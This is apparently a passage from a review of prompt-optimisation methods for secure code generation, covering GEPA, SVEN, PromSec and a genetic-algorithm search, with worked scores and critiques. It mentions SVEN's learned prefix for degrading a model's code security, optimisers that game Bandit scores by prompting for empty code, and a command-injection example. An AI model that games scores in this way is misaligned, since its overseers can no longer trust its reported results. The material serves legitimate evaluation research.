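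The joint search worked best on five of seven tasks. Examples alone usually helped more than instructions alone, except on a task whose rules depended on the case, with different answer formats for people, dates and places. Secure coding has many such rules (placeholders matter only if there is a database), so instructions may be more important there. MIPRO uses a score to select its self-made examples, so if the analyser misses a flaw, MIPRO can save the flawed program as a model answer.

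### GEPA: reflecting on failures and keeping specialists

Agrawal and colleagues' optimiser, GEPA, combines written diagnosis with evolution, and its main comparison is with MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO. It divides the training tasks into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a selection set, on which it compares prompts. It begins by scoring the starting prompt on every selection task, and then repeats these steps:

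1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a small batch of feedback tasks. Record the model's output and reasoning, the score, and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Give all this to a language model, which works out what in the prompt caused the successes and failures and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same batch. If its average score is no better, discard it.
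5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on every selection task.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. It differs from OPRO mainly in the text used in the second step, since OPRO gives the model only numerical scores as feedback on past prompts. For secure code, that text could include an analyser's report of the weakness and the line where it occurs, which contains much more information than a score of 0.

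The first step also needs explaining. An optimiser that always revises the current best prompt tends to get stuck once it stops finding improvements. GEPA therefore keeps prompts that win on different tasks. Here are three invented prompts, with 1 for a program that is both working and secure:

| | Notes lookup | File download | Password storage | System command | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
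| **Prompt A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| **Prompt B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| **Prompt C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

For each task, GEPA lists the prompts that share the top score. It then removes any prompt that is dominated by another, which means the other scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C. It then picks one of the remaining prompts to revise, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the top score, so it picks A with a probability of 3/4 and B with a probability of 1/4. B has the worst average of the three, but it contains the only wording that works for system commands, and a revision might extend it to the other tasks.

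Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule separately, on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B. The rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six benchmarks, none of them about secure code, from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. On Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights after many scored attempts. Reinforcement learning reached an average of 48.9 with 24,000 trials per benchmark, while GEPA reached 54.9 with 1,839 to 7,051 trials, most of which were used to compare prompts on the selection set. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Einstein and colleagues have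 since compared GEPA with MIPRO on secure code.

### Learning vectors instead of words

A program with access to the model's internals can use gradients again. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, used them to train soft prompts for a system called SVEN. A language model computes vectors (lists of numbers) for each fragment of text and uses the earlier ones to predict the next fragment. SVEN inserts a short series of learned vectors, called a prefix, before the first fragment, so that they influence everything that follows. The model's own weights do not change, and the prefix adds only about 0.1% more parameters.

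SVEN has one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code, which is useful for testing how easily an attacker could degrade a model. He and Vechev trained both on functions from before and after real security repairs on GitHub. They checked the repairs by hand and kept 803 pairs, covering nine types of weakness. Training minimises

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

The first two terms apply only to the code that the repair changed. L_LM falls when the secure prefix makes the repaired code more likely and the vulnerable prefix makes the original code more likely. L_CT falls when each prefix makes its own version more likely than the other prefix does. L_KL applies to the unchanged code and penalises predictions that differ from those of the original model, to preserve its programming ability. The two w's set the relative weight of the three terms. The repairs serve as examples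 of secure code, so training needs no analyser and every step is differentiable.

He and Vechev tested the result on 18 unfinished programs, most of them adapted from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot scenarios. With the secure prefix, the share of secure programs from CodeGen-2.7B, an open model, rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. They excluded duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, and checked the rest with CodeQL, but did not test whether the programs worked. On separate programming exercises, the share solved at the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. The prefix helped less with 13 types of weakness that were missing from its training data, raising the secure share from 49.1% to 57.3%. Other researchers have since re-tested SVEN under different conditions.

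The comment "The following code is secure" had no effect on CodeGen-2.7B. This is probably because the model had learned to continue text rather than follow instructions, since similar reminders do affect GPT-4o. SVEN's vectors can influence a model that ignores such comments, but they must be trained separately for each model.

### Winning by luck

An optimiser that tries many prompts on few tasks will find an apparent winner even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose that 80 prompts each have a true failure rate of 20%, and that the optimiser tries each of them on 36 tasks. A prompt should fail on about 7 tasks, but some will be lucky. The chance that a particular prompt fails on at most k tasks is

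F(k) = Σ C(36, i) · 0.2ⁱ · 0.8³⁶⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

Suppose a program tests 80 prompts on 36 tasks, and each prompt independently has a 20% chance of failing each task. A single prompt has only a 1.6% chance of failing two or fewer tasks, but the chance that at least one of the 80 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.016)⁸⁰, or about 73%. If F(k) is the chance that a single prompt fails k or fewer tasks, the expected number of failures for the luckiest prompt is the sum of (1 − F(k))⁸⁰ over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This comes to 2.03, so the winner appears to fail about 6% of tasks. A researcher who compared it on those 36 tasks with a hand-written prompt that fails 20% of the time would report a large improvement, even though both prompts have the same true failure rate.

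The calculation assumes that the prompts succeed and fail independently. If there are some tasks on which every prompt fails, luck affects the scores less. Adding tasks also reduces the effect of luck, but only gradually. With 360 tasks, the luckiest of the 80 prompts would still appear to fail on only about 15% of them.

The remedy is to test the winner on held-out tasks, which were not used in the search. Tony, Pintor and colleagues set aside 114. We would expect the lucky prompt in the example to fail about 23 of them, which is 20% again. The held-out tasks must not influence the choice of prompt, because if a researcher tries ten finalists on them and reports the best one, luck will inflate the result again. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on OPRO's training problems was often 5% to 20% higher than on its test problems, although most of the optimised prompts still beat the hand-written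 ones.

### Winning by doing nothing

Held-out tasks cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Here is a third version of the function that looks up a user's notes:

```python
def find_notes(db, owner, title):
    return []
```

The empty version of `find_notes` contains no SQL, so an analyser has nothing to flag. Tony and colleagues computed a score for their 36 reference tasks by multiplying the severity of each Bandit finding by Bandit's confidence in it, each on a scale from 1 to 3, and adding up the results. Lower totals are better. Bandit gives the SQL string in the unsafe version medium severity and low confidence, which adds 2 × 1 = 2 points. The version with placeholders and the empty version both score 0. The score also penalises code with errors that Bandit encounters during analysis, but the empty function is valid Python, so this penalty doesn't apply.

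For some tasks, an empty function even scores better than a carefully written program. Bandit warns about any use of Python's module for running system commands, so a program that runs a command as the task requires scores worse than one that leaves it out. A search guided by such a score may therefore favour prompts that make the model do less. Hand-written prompts can also have this effect, as the programs missing from Llama's output in Urmi and colleagues' experiment showed.

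Optimisers are good at finding prompts that score well, whatever the score rewards. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that wrong answers counted as success, GEPA found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey and the Nile into ordinary instructions. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with a placeholder instead of an answer.

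Scoring prompts by the secure-and-functional rate removes this incentive, but someone has to write tests for every task in the search. The tests must check that the results are correct, because a test that only checked whether `find_notes` returns a list would pass the empty version.

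## Rewriting each prompt from repaired code: the PromSec experiments

The optimisers described so far search for one prompt that suits many tasks. PromSec, which Nazzal and Khreishah presented at a security conference in October 2024, writes a new prompt for every program. It repairs the program, asks the language model to describe the repaired version, and uses that description as the next prompt.

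Unlike SVEN, PromSec treats the model as a black box: it only sends text and reads the reply. It was probably the first prompt optimiser for secure code to do so. Most of Nazzal and Khreishah's experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a few used Google's Bard and Meta's CodeLlama. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact counts of weaknesses are out of date.

### The objective for a single program

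For each program, PromSec looks for the prompt

p* = argmin over p of [α · k(c) + β · d(c, c₀)]

Here p is a prompt, c is the code the model writes from it, and k(c) is the number of weaknesses the analyser finds in c. The original program is c₀, and d(c, c₀) measures how much the new code's behaviour differs from the original's. "Argmin" means the p that makes the expression in brackets smallest, and the weights α and β set how much each part counts.

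Suppose both weights are 1, as in the experiments, and d ranges from 0 for the same functionality to 1 for unrelated functionality. A prompt that leaves one weakness in an otherwise unchanged program scores 1. A prompt that produces code with no weaknesses but much of the functionality missing might score 0.5, and would be preferred. The formula in the previous section set a minimum share of working programs, but this one lets a gain in security offset a loss of functionality. Nazzal and Khreishah found that raising α relative to β made the code slightly more secure and less similar to the original.

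### From a flagged program to a new prompt

Since words can't be adjusted by small amounts, PromSec improves the code instead and derives the prompt from the result:

1. The model writes a program from the user's request. PromSec can also start from an existing program, in which case the model first writes a prompt describing it.
2. An analyser, Bandit for Python or SpotBugs for Java, scans the program. If it finds nothing, PromSec returns the program and stops.
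3. Otherwise, PromSec converts the program into a graph, a set of points joined by lines.
4. A small neural network, trained beforehand, proposes a changed graph that should contain fewer weaknesses.
5. PromSec rebuilds code from the changed graph.
6. The language model reads the rebuilt code and writes a detailed prompt that could have produced it.
7. The model writes a new program from that prompt, and PromSec returns to step 2.

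The loop ends when the analyser finds nothing or after a fixed number of rounds. Each round calls the model twice, once to write the prompt and once to write the program.

If the graph network replaced the joined SQL string in the first section's `find_notes` function with placeholders, the model might describe the result as "a function that looks up notes by title with a parameterised query". The next program would then probably use placeholders too. But the description omits the rule that users may see only their own notes. A model that followed it could write a function with no SQL injection that returns every user's notes with a given title, and Bandit would not flag it. Anything the description omits is lost because PromSec carries over only the prompt, whereas in RCI the model still has its earlier code when it writes the improved version.

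The loop never checks whether the new program still works. Its stopping rule uses only k, so whether the program keeps its original function depends on how well the graph network was trained and how complete the description is.

In one case that Nazzal and Khreishah trace in full, a Python program asks the user for a command and runs it with `subprocess.getoutput(command)`, which passes the text to the operating system's shell. After PromSec runs, the program uses `subprocess.check_output(shlex.split(command))`, which splits the text into a program name and its arguments and starts that program without a shell. The new prompt differs mainly in asking the model to keep user input separate from the commands.

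This repair is weaker than it looks. Without a shell, a user can no longer attach a second command with a semicolon, but the user still types the whole command and can enter one that deletes files. Bandit would probably flag the new version too, because its default rules warn about any use of the `subprocess` module. The model wrote both prompts by describing code that does not validate its input, and it included that flaw in both descriptions.

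### Training the graph network

PromSec can use three kinds of graph. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest, a control-flow graph shows the orders in which its steps can run, and a data-flow graph shows where each value comes from and where it goes. Control-flow graphs gave the best results and data-flow graphs the worst. The poor result for data-flow graphs is a little surprising, since SQL injection depends on where data ends up, but Nazzal and Khreishah think these graphs capture too little of a program's logic.

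A flaw has many correct repairs, which makes it difficult to train the network on flawed programs paired with their correct repairs. To demonstrate this, Nazzal and Khreishah had a language model write three clean versions of each of 100 Python programs, and checked by hand that every version kept the original's function. The graphs of the clean versions differed from one another about as much as they differed from the graph of the original.

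PromSec therefore uses a generative adversarial network, two networks trained against each other. The generator produces changed graphs, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the graphs of real programs. Training reduces the generator's loss, part of which falls when the discriminator classifies a generated graph as real. This encourages plausible code, but not necessarily secure code.

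The other part rewards the generator for removing weaknesses while keeping the graph similar:

L = −log [E / (E + Σⱼ Eⱼ)], where E = exp(α · Δk + β · S)

Δk is the number of weaknesses removed, and S is the similarity between the old and new graphs. Each Eⱼ is the same expression calculated for the original program and another program j from the training set. For example, removing two weaknesses lowers L from 1.11 to 0.24 if S is 0.9, both weights are 1, and the Eⱼ add up to 5.

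The published formula has a minus sign in the exponent. With that sign, removing weaknesses or keeping the graph similar would raise the loss, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The minus sign is probably a misprint, so the version above corrects it.

Nazzal and Khreishah describe the loss as differentiable, so that training can use gradients. But Δk comes from running an analyser on finished code, and the equations do not show how a gradient could pass through the analyser. If Δk enters as a plain number, this part of the loss can train the network to make a graph more similar to the original but not to make it more secure.

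### The hand-written rivals

Nazzal and Khreishah compared PromSec with hand-written prompts adapted from *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (2021), a study of program repair. In it, Pearce, Tan and colleagues took programs in which CodeQL had found a flaw and asked the code models of the time to replace the faulty part. Their seven prompt templates differ in how much of the faulty code and the error report they include.

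Two of the seven templates are variants for larger C projects that use a different comment style. The team compared the other five on seven short programs, with 2,000 attempts per template. The table gives shares of the programs that compiled.

| What the model sees | Vulnerable | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code deleted, no explanation | 26% | 49% | 40% |
| Faulty code deleted, comment "bugfix: fixed [error name]" | 20% | 44% | 37% |
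| Faulty code deleted, comment "fixed [error name] bug" | 26% | 49% | 39% |
| Faulty code shown in a comment | 42% | 85% | 49% |
| Faulty code shown, with CodeQL's message | 36% | 84% | 52% |

When the prompt left out the faulty code, the model often could not tell what the program should do. In one case it wrote a safe greeting page that failed the functional test because the prompt did not mention the HTML tags required around the greeting. The fullest template produced the most code that was both working and secure, although a template that left out the faulty code produced the fewest vulnerable programs. The ranking of the templates varied a good deal between programs and models, and for one of the seven programs the templates with little context did far better.

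Nazzal and Khreishah kept the template with no help and replaced the other six. Theirs add different combinations of what an analyser reports:

| Template | Information about the weaknesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Line numbers |
| 3 | CWE numbers |
| 4 | Line numbers and CWE numbers |
| 5 | Line numbers and the analyser's confidence |
| 6 | CWE numbers and the analyser's confidence |
| 7 | All of these |

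The PromSec paper used the templates in two ways. In the single pass, it tried all seven on each program and looked at the best and the worst result. In the iterated version, it repeated this, each time continuing from the result with the fewest findings. PromSec was not compared with RCI or with a general reminder such as "write secure code", so the experiments do not show whether it beats the hand-written prompts that did best in other studies.

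### Results on 100 Python programs

Nazzal and Khreishah trained the graph network on 500 graphs, then ran PromSec on 100 test programs for up to 20 rounds. The programs came from MITRE's and CodeQL's documentation and from Pearce and colleagues' hand-written examples, so most of the evidence is about repairing existing programs. The counts "before PromSec" describe code collected to study weaknesses and don't measure how often GPT-3.5 Turbo writes insecure code.

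Bandit found no weaknesses in about 32% of the programs after one round and 49% after two, and most of the weaknesses were gone by the twentieth round. The single pass left more weaknesses, even when Nazzal and Khreishah picked the best template for each program. Iterating the templates removed more weaknesses than the single pass, but it changed the programs' graphs more.

The template that said nothing about security gave the best result for about a third of the programs. GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently removed many weaknesses just by rewriting the program. Nazzal and Khreishah took this as support for Pearce and colleagues' observation that more context does not always help. The two studies agree if one counts only weaknesses. But Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the programs worked, and concluded from those results that a robust prompt should contain more detail.

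To preserve the code's function, Nazzal and Khreishah relied mainly on how similar the old and new graphs were, which is a rough substitute for checking what the code does. Changing `title = ?` to `title <> ?` in `find_notes` barely alters the graph, but `find_notes` then returns every note except the one Maria wanted. Their own experiment with three clean versions of each program shows the opposite error, since programs with the same function had quite different graphs.

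They also ran a more direct test called fuzzing, which feeds random inputs to the old and new programs and compares the outputs. They prepared 20 programs with command injection or SQL injection, and ran 1,000 trials on each. A program passed if the average difference in output was below 0.01. All three methods had removed every weakness that the analyser could find, but they differed sharply in how much function survived:

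| | PromSec | Templates, single pass | Templates, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed fuzzing | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Each round of the iterated templates kept the program with the fewest findings, whether or not it still worked, a problem described in the previous section. PromSec's lead over them is too large to be luck. Its perfect score is a less reliable estimate, because a method that broke one program in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. Nazzal and Khreishah also had to choose programs whose inputs and outputs are easy to compare, which rules out much ordinary software.

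The average costs per program were as follows:

| | Templates, single pass | PromSec, one round | Templates, iterated | PromSec, up to 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 35.6 | 10.0 | 649.2 | 70.9 |
| Calls to the model | 7.0 | 2.0 | 127.5 | 14.4 |
| Tokens sent | 1,153 | 359 | 22,756 | 2,360 |
| Tokens received | 575 | 256 | 10,348 | 1,904 |
| Analyser scans | 7.0 | 1.0 | 127.5 | 6.9 |

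PromSec used about a ninth of the time and calls that the iterated templates did. Nazzal and Khreishah claim in their summary that time, calls and scans all fell more than tenfold, but only scans fell that much.

They also write that PromSec needs three rounds on average, and argue that it therefore uses fewer resources than a single pass through the templates. At two calls per round, however, the average of 14.4 calls amounts to about seven rounds rather than three. The full procedure took about twice as much time and twice as many calls as trying all seven templates once. If these averages cover the same 100 programs, the half that was not clean after two rounds went through about ten more on average. A hand-written reminder adds no calls to an ordinary request, and one round of RCI adds two.

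### Unseen weaknesses, other models and Java

Nazzal and Khreishah tested whether PromSec could fix weaknesses that were absent from its network's training set. In separate experiments, they removed all examples of command injection, of both command and SQL injection, and of hard-coded passwords, then tested PromSec on programs that contained the removed weaknesses. PromSec became only slightly less effective. They suggest that related weaknesses share a remedy, since command injection and SQL injection both come from poor control of user input.

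The Java experiments began with written requests instead of existing programs, which is closer to how people use a code model. One network was trained on 200 Java programs and tested on 100 further requests. The network trained on Python did almost as well on the same requests.

This is encouraging if the network has learned something general about insecure code, but it could also mean that the details of its training matter less than expected. Any change to the graph may remove the flagged lines, and the language model then writes a plausible program around the gap. A trial with an untrained network would help separate these explanations, because it would change the code without having learned anything about security.

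Nazzal and Khreishah also gave Bard and CodeLlama-13B the prompts that PromSec had produced with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and very few weaknesses remained in the resulting code.

This test is the best evidence that the wording of the prompts has an effect of its own. Neither model saw the repaired code, so any help must have come through the text of the prompts. But the test compared the results only with the weaknesses present before PromSec was applied. To measure how much the new wording contributed, one would also need to know how many weaknesses the two models produce from a plain description of the same program.

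### How much the prompt contributes

Two further experiments each removed a part of PromSec. Without the graph network, the language model repeatedly described and rewrote its own code. The programs stayed similar to the originals, but far more weaknesses remained. Without the language model, the graph network repeatedly changed the program. It removed about as many weaknesses as the full system, but the graphs became less similar to the originals.

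The graph network therefore seems to account for most of the security improvement, while the language model restores the functionality that the network breaks. PromSec is in effect a code repair program that uses a prompt as an intermediate step. Giving the model the rebuilt code and asking it to fix whatever was broken might work equally well. Nazzal and Khreishah did not compare PromSec with this simpler procedure, so whether turning the code into a prompt helps is unknown.

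The choice of analyser also favours PromSec. Bandit's findings contribute to the training loss, determine when the loop stops, and provide the final score on the Python programs, so weaknesses that Bandit cannot detect affect neither the optimisation nor that score. PromSec also has up to 20 attempts to produce a program that Bandit accepts. If each attempt had a 20% chance of passing, without improving between attempts, about 99% of programs would pass at least once.

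The published figures do not rule out that kind of luck. If 32% of programs are clean after one round and the second round has the same chance of success, 54% should be clean after two, but PromSec reached 49%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to PromSec, because the programs left after the first round are probably harder. There is also evidence that retrying alone isn't enough. The iterated templates used about 18 rounds on average, so many programs must have come close to the limit without becoming clean.

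The strongest evidence that PromSec changes what programs do comes from *Demo* (Ton, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a short paper at the same conference whose authors include the whole PromSec team. *Demo* describes SGCode, a website that lets people use PromSec. The researchers ran it on PromSec's test data and inspected the output by hand. With commercial models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, about 98% of the generated programs had partly or fully changed in function.

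That is hard to reconcile with 20 passes out of 20. Ton and colleagues do not define a partial change, and some of the changes may have been harmless. The 20 fuzzed programs were also built for easy testing, and may have been simpler to describe than the rest. Still, Ton and colleagues attribute the changes to information lost through repeated rewriting of the prompt, which is the central step of the method.

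Researchers outside the team have since tested PromSec with several analysers and with functional tests. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) and *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) both argue against judging a program's security separately from whether it works.

Nazzal and Khreishah accept that static analysers cover only some flaws, and that fuzzing measures function more accurately than graph similarity does. They used fuzzing on only a few programs because each test has to be prepared by hand. The types of security weakness in their data limited what they could test, although they expect PromSec to generalise. They leave open how best to split up a program that is too long for the language model to read at once.

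PromSec must also repeat the whole process for each new program. Nazzal and Khreishah suggest collecting the first, intermediate and final prompts from many runs and training a smaller language model on them. Such a model could rewrite a request directly, without the graph network.

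## Evolving one reusable instruction: the genetic-algorithm experiments

In a genetic-algorithm study that appeared in February 2026, Tony, Pintor and colleagues searched for one instruction that a developer can place before any Python task, whereas PromSec rewrites the prompt for every program. The search runs once, and each later request takes a single call to the model. The starting prompts already ask for secure code, so the experiment tests whether a search can improve on hand-written security prompts.

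The team ran a separate search for each of five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the open models CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B. The models date from 2023 or 2024 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the weakness rates are out of date. The breakdown by type of weakness is still useful because it suggests which kinds of mistake a better prompt can prevent.

### One round of the search

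The search starts from five hand-written seed prompts of about 12 words each. One asks for Python code that "is very secure", and another for code that "prevents all CWEs". The team modelled them on the naive-secure and comprehensive prompts from Tony's earlier comparison. The 36 reference tasks come from LLMSecEval, two for each of its 18 weakness types.

Each round has four steps:

1. The code model writes a program for every combination of prompt and reference task.
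2. Bandit scans the programs, and the search computes a score for each prompt.
3. The search keeps the four prompts with the lowest scores.
4. Five rewording techniques each produce four variants of every surviving prompt. This gives up to 80 new prompts for the next round, after the removal of duplicates.

After six rounds, the search returns the five lowest-scoring prompts from all rounds. Many genetic algorithms also combine two parents, as EvoPrompt does. Tony and colleagues left this step out because it had much the same effect as paraphrasing on such short prompts.

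They chose six rounds after a 20-round trial with GPT-3.5, in which they rated the prompts and some of the code by hand. Quality declined sharply from about the seventh round. By the eighth, GPT-3.5 mostly described the task instead of writing code. One of the failed prompts they list contains the words "exploit these vulnerabilities". The automatic score was not enough to prevent this decline, so a person had to decide when to stop the search.

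### Working out a score

The score of a prompt is

S = Σ (Σ severity × confidence + e) + E

The inner sum covers Bandit's findings in one program, and the outer sum covers all the programs. Low, medium and high ratings count as 1, 2 and 3. The penalty e is 10 for a program with errors and 0 otherwise, and E is 100 if more than half the programs have errors.

Bandit's *app_debug.py* gives Flask's debug mode high severity and medium confidence. A password written into the code has low severity and medium confidence in Bandit, while a shell command built from a user's input is high on both scales. Suppose that a prompt produces these three programs:

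| Program | Problem | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Notes website | Flask's debug mode is on | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Notes website | The code contains a password | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| User lookup | A shell command includes the user's input | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| File converter | Syntax error | 10 |

The prompt scores 27. Only one of the three programs has an error, so the extra 100 points do not apply. If a new version of the prompt makes the model turn debug mode off and changes nothing else, the score falls to 21.

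The penalty for broken code is fairly small. Bandit can't scan a program that it can't parse, so a broken program gets a 10-point penalty whatever else is wrong with it. If the notes website also contained the shell command, its penalty would be 17 points, so a version with a syntax error would score better.

### Rewording with and without security knowledge

Three of the five techniques are generic, which means that they could reword any kind of prompt:

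- Back translation puts the prompt into French, German, Spanish or Italian and then back into English.
- Paraphrasing uses a small language model to restate the prompt.
- Word filling (cloze) blanks out one or two random words and has another small model guess replacements.

These techniques rarely added new advice. The best generic prompts average about 13 words, and their requests for security are as general as those in the seeds. Some are barely grammatical. One that worked well on GPT-3.5 begins "Write Python there provides the following task description".

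The two security-specific techniques use a larger model, Gemini Pro. In self-guided mutation, Gemini Pro rewrites the prompt to make secure code more likely. The team had to tell it not to write the code itself, invent a task, or make the prompt too long. In feedback-guided mutation, Gemini Pro also receives the five warnings that Bandit gave most often on the reference tasks in that round, and incorporates them into the prompt.

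The resulting prompts are much longer and more specific. One for DeepSeek-Coder includes the line "Prevent the Flask app from running with debug=True" and advice against hard-coded passwords. It also lists passwords that Bandit had flagged, such as "Thisisasecret!", which are useless in a prompt for other tasks. One for GPT-4 warns about "Encoded passwords", probably because back translation garbled "hard-coded".

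### Results on 114 held-out tasks

Tony and colleagues compared the five seeds with the five best prompts from a search that used only the generic techniques, and with the five best from a search that used all five techniques. They tested every prompt on the 114 held-out LLMSecEval tasks. The table shows the average number of findings per valid program.

| Model | Bandit: seeds | Bandit: generic | Bandit: full | CodeQL: seeds | CodeQL: generic | CodeQL: full |
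|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.471 | 0.281 | 0.244 | 0.245 | 0.095 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4 | 0.718 | 0.522 | 0.319 | 0.457 | 0.422 | 0.276 |
| CodeLlama | 0.626 | 0.556 | 0.463 | 0.246 | 0.183 | 0.154 |
| Gemini | 0.598 | 0.480 | 0.363 | 0.470 | 0.342 | 0.294 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.349 | 0.528 | 0.441 | 0.161 |

The full search beat the seeds in all ten comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all except CodeLlama measured with Bandit and GPT-3.5 measured with CodeQL. The full search was significantly better than the generic search only on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder, where the result held with both analysers.

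GPT-3.5's generic prompts have the lowest rate in the table, 0.095, partly because they often produced no usable code. Of 570 attempts, 111 gave no valid program, compared with 19 for the seeds and 1 for the full search. The valid programs were also shorter, averaging 13 lines instead of 17.

The comparison somewhat favours the search. It compares the prompts the search selected with the average of all five seeds, but a developer with five hand-written prompts could also test them and keep the best. This matters most for the generic search. The generic prompts shown for GPT-4 and Gemini are near copies of the seed that asks for code that "prevents all CWEs". If that seed was already the best of the five on those models, much of the gain came from choosing it, and the rewording added little. The published results do not give scores for each seed.

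### How much of the gain comes from one setting

Most of the improvement on three of the models comes from turning off Flask's debug mode, which also accounted for most of RCI's success on GPT-4. Leaving debug mode on is a real danger, and according to Bandit's documentation for *B201*, it probably caused the 2015 Patreon breach.

Bandit's debug-mode findings fall under CWE-94 (code injection). CodeQL also has a rule for this setting, *Flask app is run in debug mode*, and Tony and colleagues count its findings under CWE-200 (information exposure), together with error messages that reveal too much. The next table adds up the published counts, separating these two categories from all others. Each cell gives the number of findings with the seeds, then with the full search.

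| Model | Bandit: code injection | Bandit: all others | CodeQL: information exposure | CodeQL: all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 → 0 | 245 → 139 | 42 → 10 | 93 → 117 |
| GPT-4 | 146 → 0 | 263 → 181 | 172 → 50 | 89 → 106 |
| CodeLlama | 47 → 11 | 266 → 228 | 53 → 33 | 76 → 45 |
| Gemini | 110 → 2 | 231 → 204 | 196 → 30 | 72 → 137 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 232 → 1 | 263 → 198 | 242 → 17 | 58 → 75 |

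The drop in code injection findings accounts for nearly two thirds of the total fall in Bandit's findings on GPT-4, and about four fifths on Gemini and DeepSeek-Coder. Excluding code injection, findings fell by 31% instead of 56% on GPT-4, and by 12% instead of 39% on Gemini. GPT-3.5's code rarely turned debug mode on, and its gains are spread over several weaknesses.

The team checked the results with CodeQL because the search had optimised against Bandit. But both tools flag the same debug-mode line, so their agreement on it is not independent evidence that the programs became safer in general. Excluding information exposure, CodeQL found more weaknesses after the full search in code from every model except CodeLlama.

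Debug mode is well suited to a prompt because the rule fits in one line, applies to every Flask program, and doesn't change what the program does for its users. Two other weaknesses that fell sharply on GPT-4 have similarly simple remedies. Findings of hard-coded passwords fell from 88 to 33, often because the program read the password from its environment instead. Findings of predictable random numbers fell from 39 to 2 because the programs used Python's `secrets` module.

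An explicit rule isn't always necessary. Gemini's five best prompts contain no list of Bandit's warnings and consist mostly of general advice, such as validating input and handling errors properly, yet code-injection findings fell from 110 to 2. A longer and more insistent request for security may have been enough.

A programmer could write such advice by hand in a few minutes, particularly after scanning some of the model's programs with Bandit. Tony and colleagues did not test a hand-written prompt containing the same rules. Their experiment shows that specific advice works better than a general reminder on some models, but it does not show that a search is needed to find that advice.

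### Why command-injection findings hardly changed on GPT-4

On GPT-4, Bandit's findings of command injection fell only from 112 to 105. One reason is that some tasks explicitly ask for a command, such as the LLMSecEval task of searching a system file for a username. A model might write this:

```python
os.system("cat /etc/passwd | grep " + name)
```

If the user enters `maria; rm notes.db` as the name, the shell runs the search and then deletes a file. This safer version runs the search program directly, so the semicolon has no special meaning:

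```python
subprocess.run(["grep", name, "/etc/passwd"])
```

Bandit reports one finding for the unsafe version, worth 9 points. It reports three for the safer version: the direct call, the missing full path to `grep`, and the import of `subprocess`, since Bandit's *blacklist_imports* flags any import of that module. Each of the three has low severity and high confidence and is worth 3 points, so the safer version also scores 9, even though it fixes the vulnerability.

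A search guided by this score does not favour prompts that produce the safer version. It can lower the score by getting the model to avoid commands altogether, and the models sometimes did so, for example by listing files with a Python function instead of `ls`. Command-injection findings fell by about a third on GPT-3.5 and by half on CodeLlama. GPT-4 had similar totals before and after, which could hide an improvement, and its 105 remaining findings do not show how many programs an attacker could exploit.

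Tony and colleagues checked the warnings for 300 programs by hand and judged 10.6% of Bandit's and 6.6% of CodeQL's to be false alarms. Bandit's false alarms mainly concerned imports of `subprocess` and random numbers that had nothing to do with security. Tony and colleagues argue that false alarms affect all the prompts equally and so hardly change the ranking. This is doubtful for prompts that a search has selected using Bandit's warnings, because avoiding a false alarm improves the score as much as fixing a real flaw.

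### Advice that satisfies Bandit but not CodeQL

One prompt that Gemini Pro wrote from Bandit's warnings recommends "a strong hash function (e.g., SHA-256) instead of MD5". Programs use hash functions to store passwords in scrambled form. SHA-256 is better than MD5 for many purposes, but it is a poor choice for passwords because its speed lets someone who steals the database test enormous numbers of guesses. CodeQL flagged programs that hashed passwords with SHA-256, but Bandit rarely did.

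With the full search, CodeQL's findings of weak cryptography rose from 51 to 76 on GPT-3.5 and from 38 to 91 on Gemini. The increase on GPT-3.5 largely explains why the full search barely improved that model's CodeQL result. The team suggests that the search failed to address this weakness because Bandit seldom flagged it. Judging by the SHA-256 example, some evolved prompts may also have encouraged weak cryptography.

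Using both analysers in the search would help with this problem, and Tony and colleagues propose adding CodeQL. But a third tool or an exploit test could still reveal weaknesses that neither analyser detects.

### Tasks from another dataset

The team also tested the prompts on SecurityEval, a collection of 121 unfinished Python programs whose comments describe what is missing. It covers 69 types of weakness, compared with LLMSecEval's 18. Good results on SecurityEval would suggest that the prompts had not merely adapted to the reference tasks.

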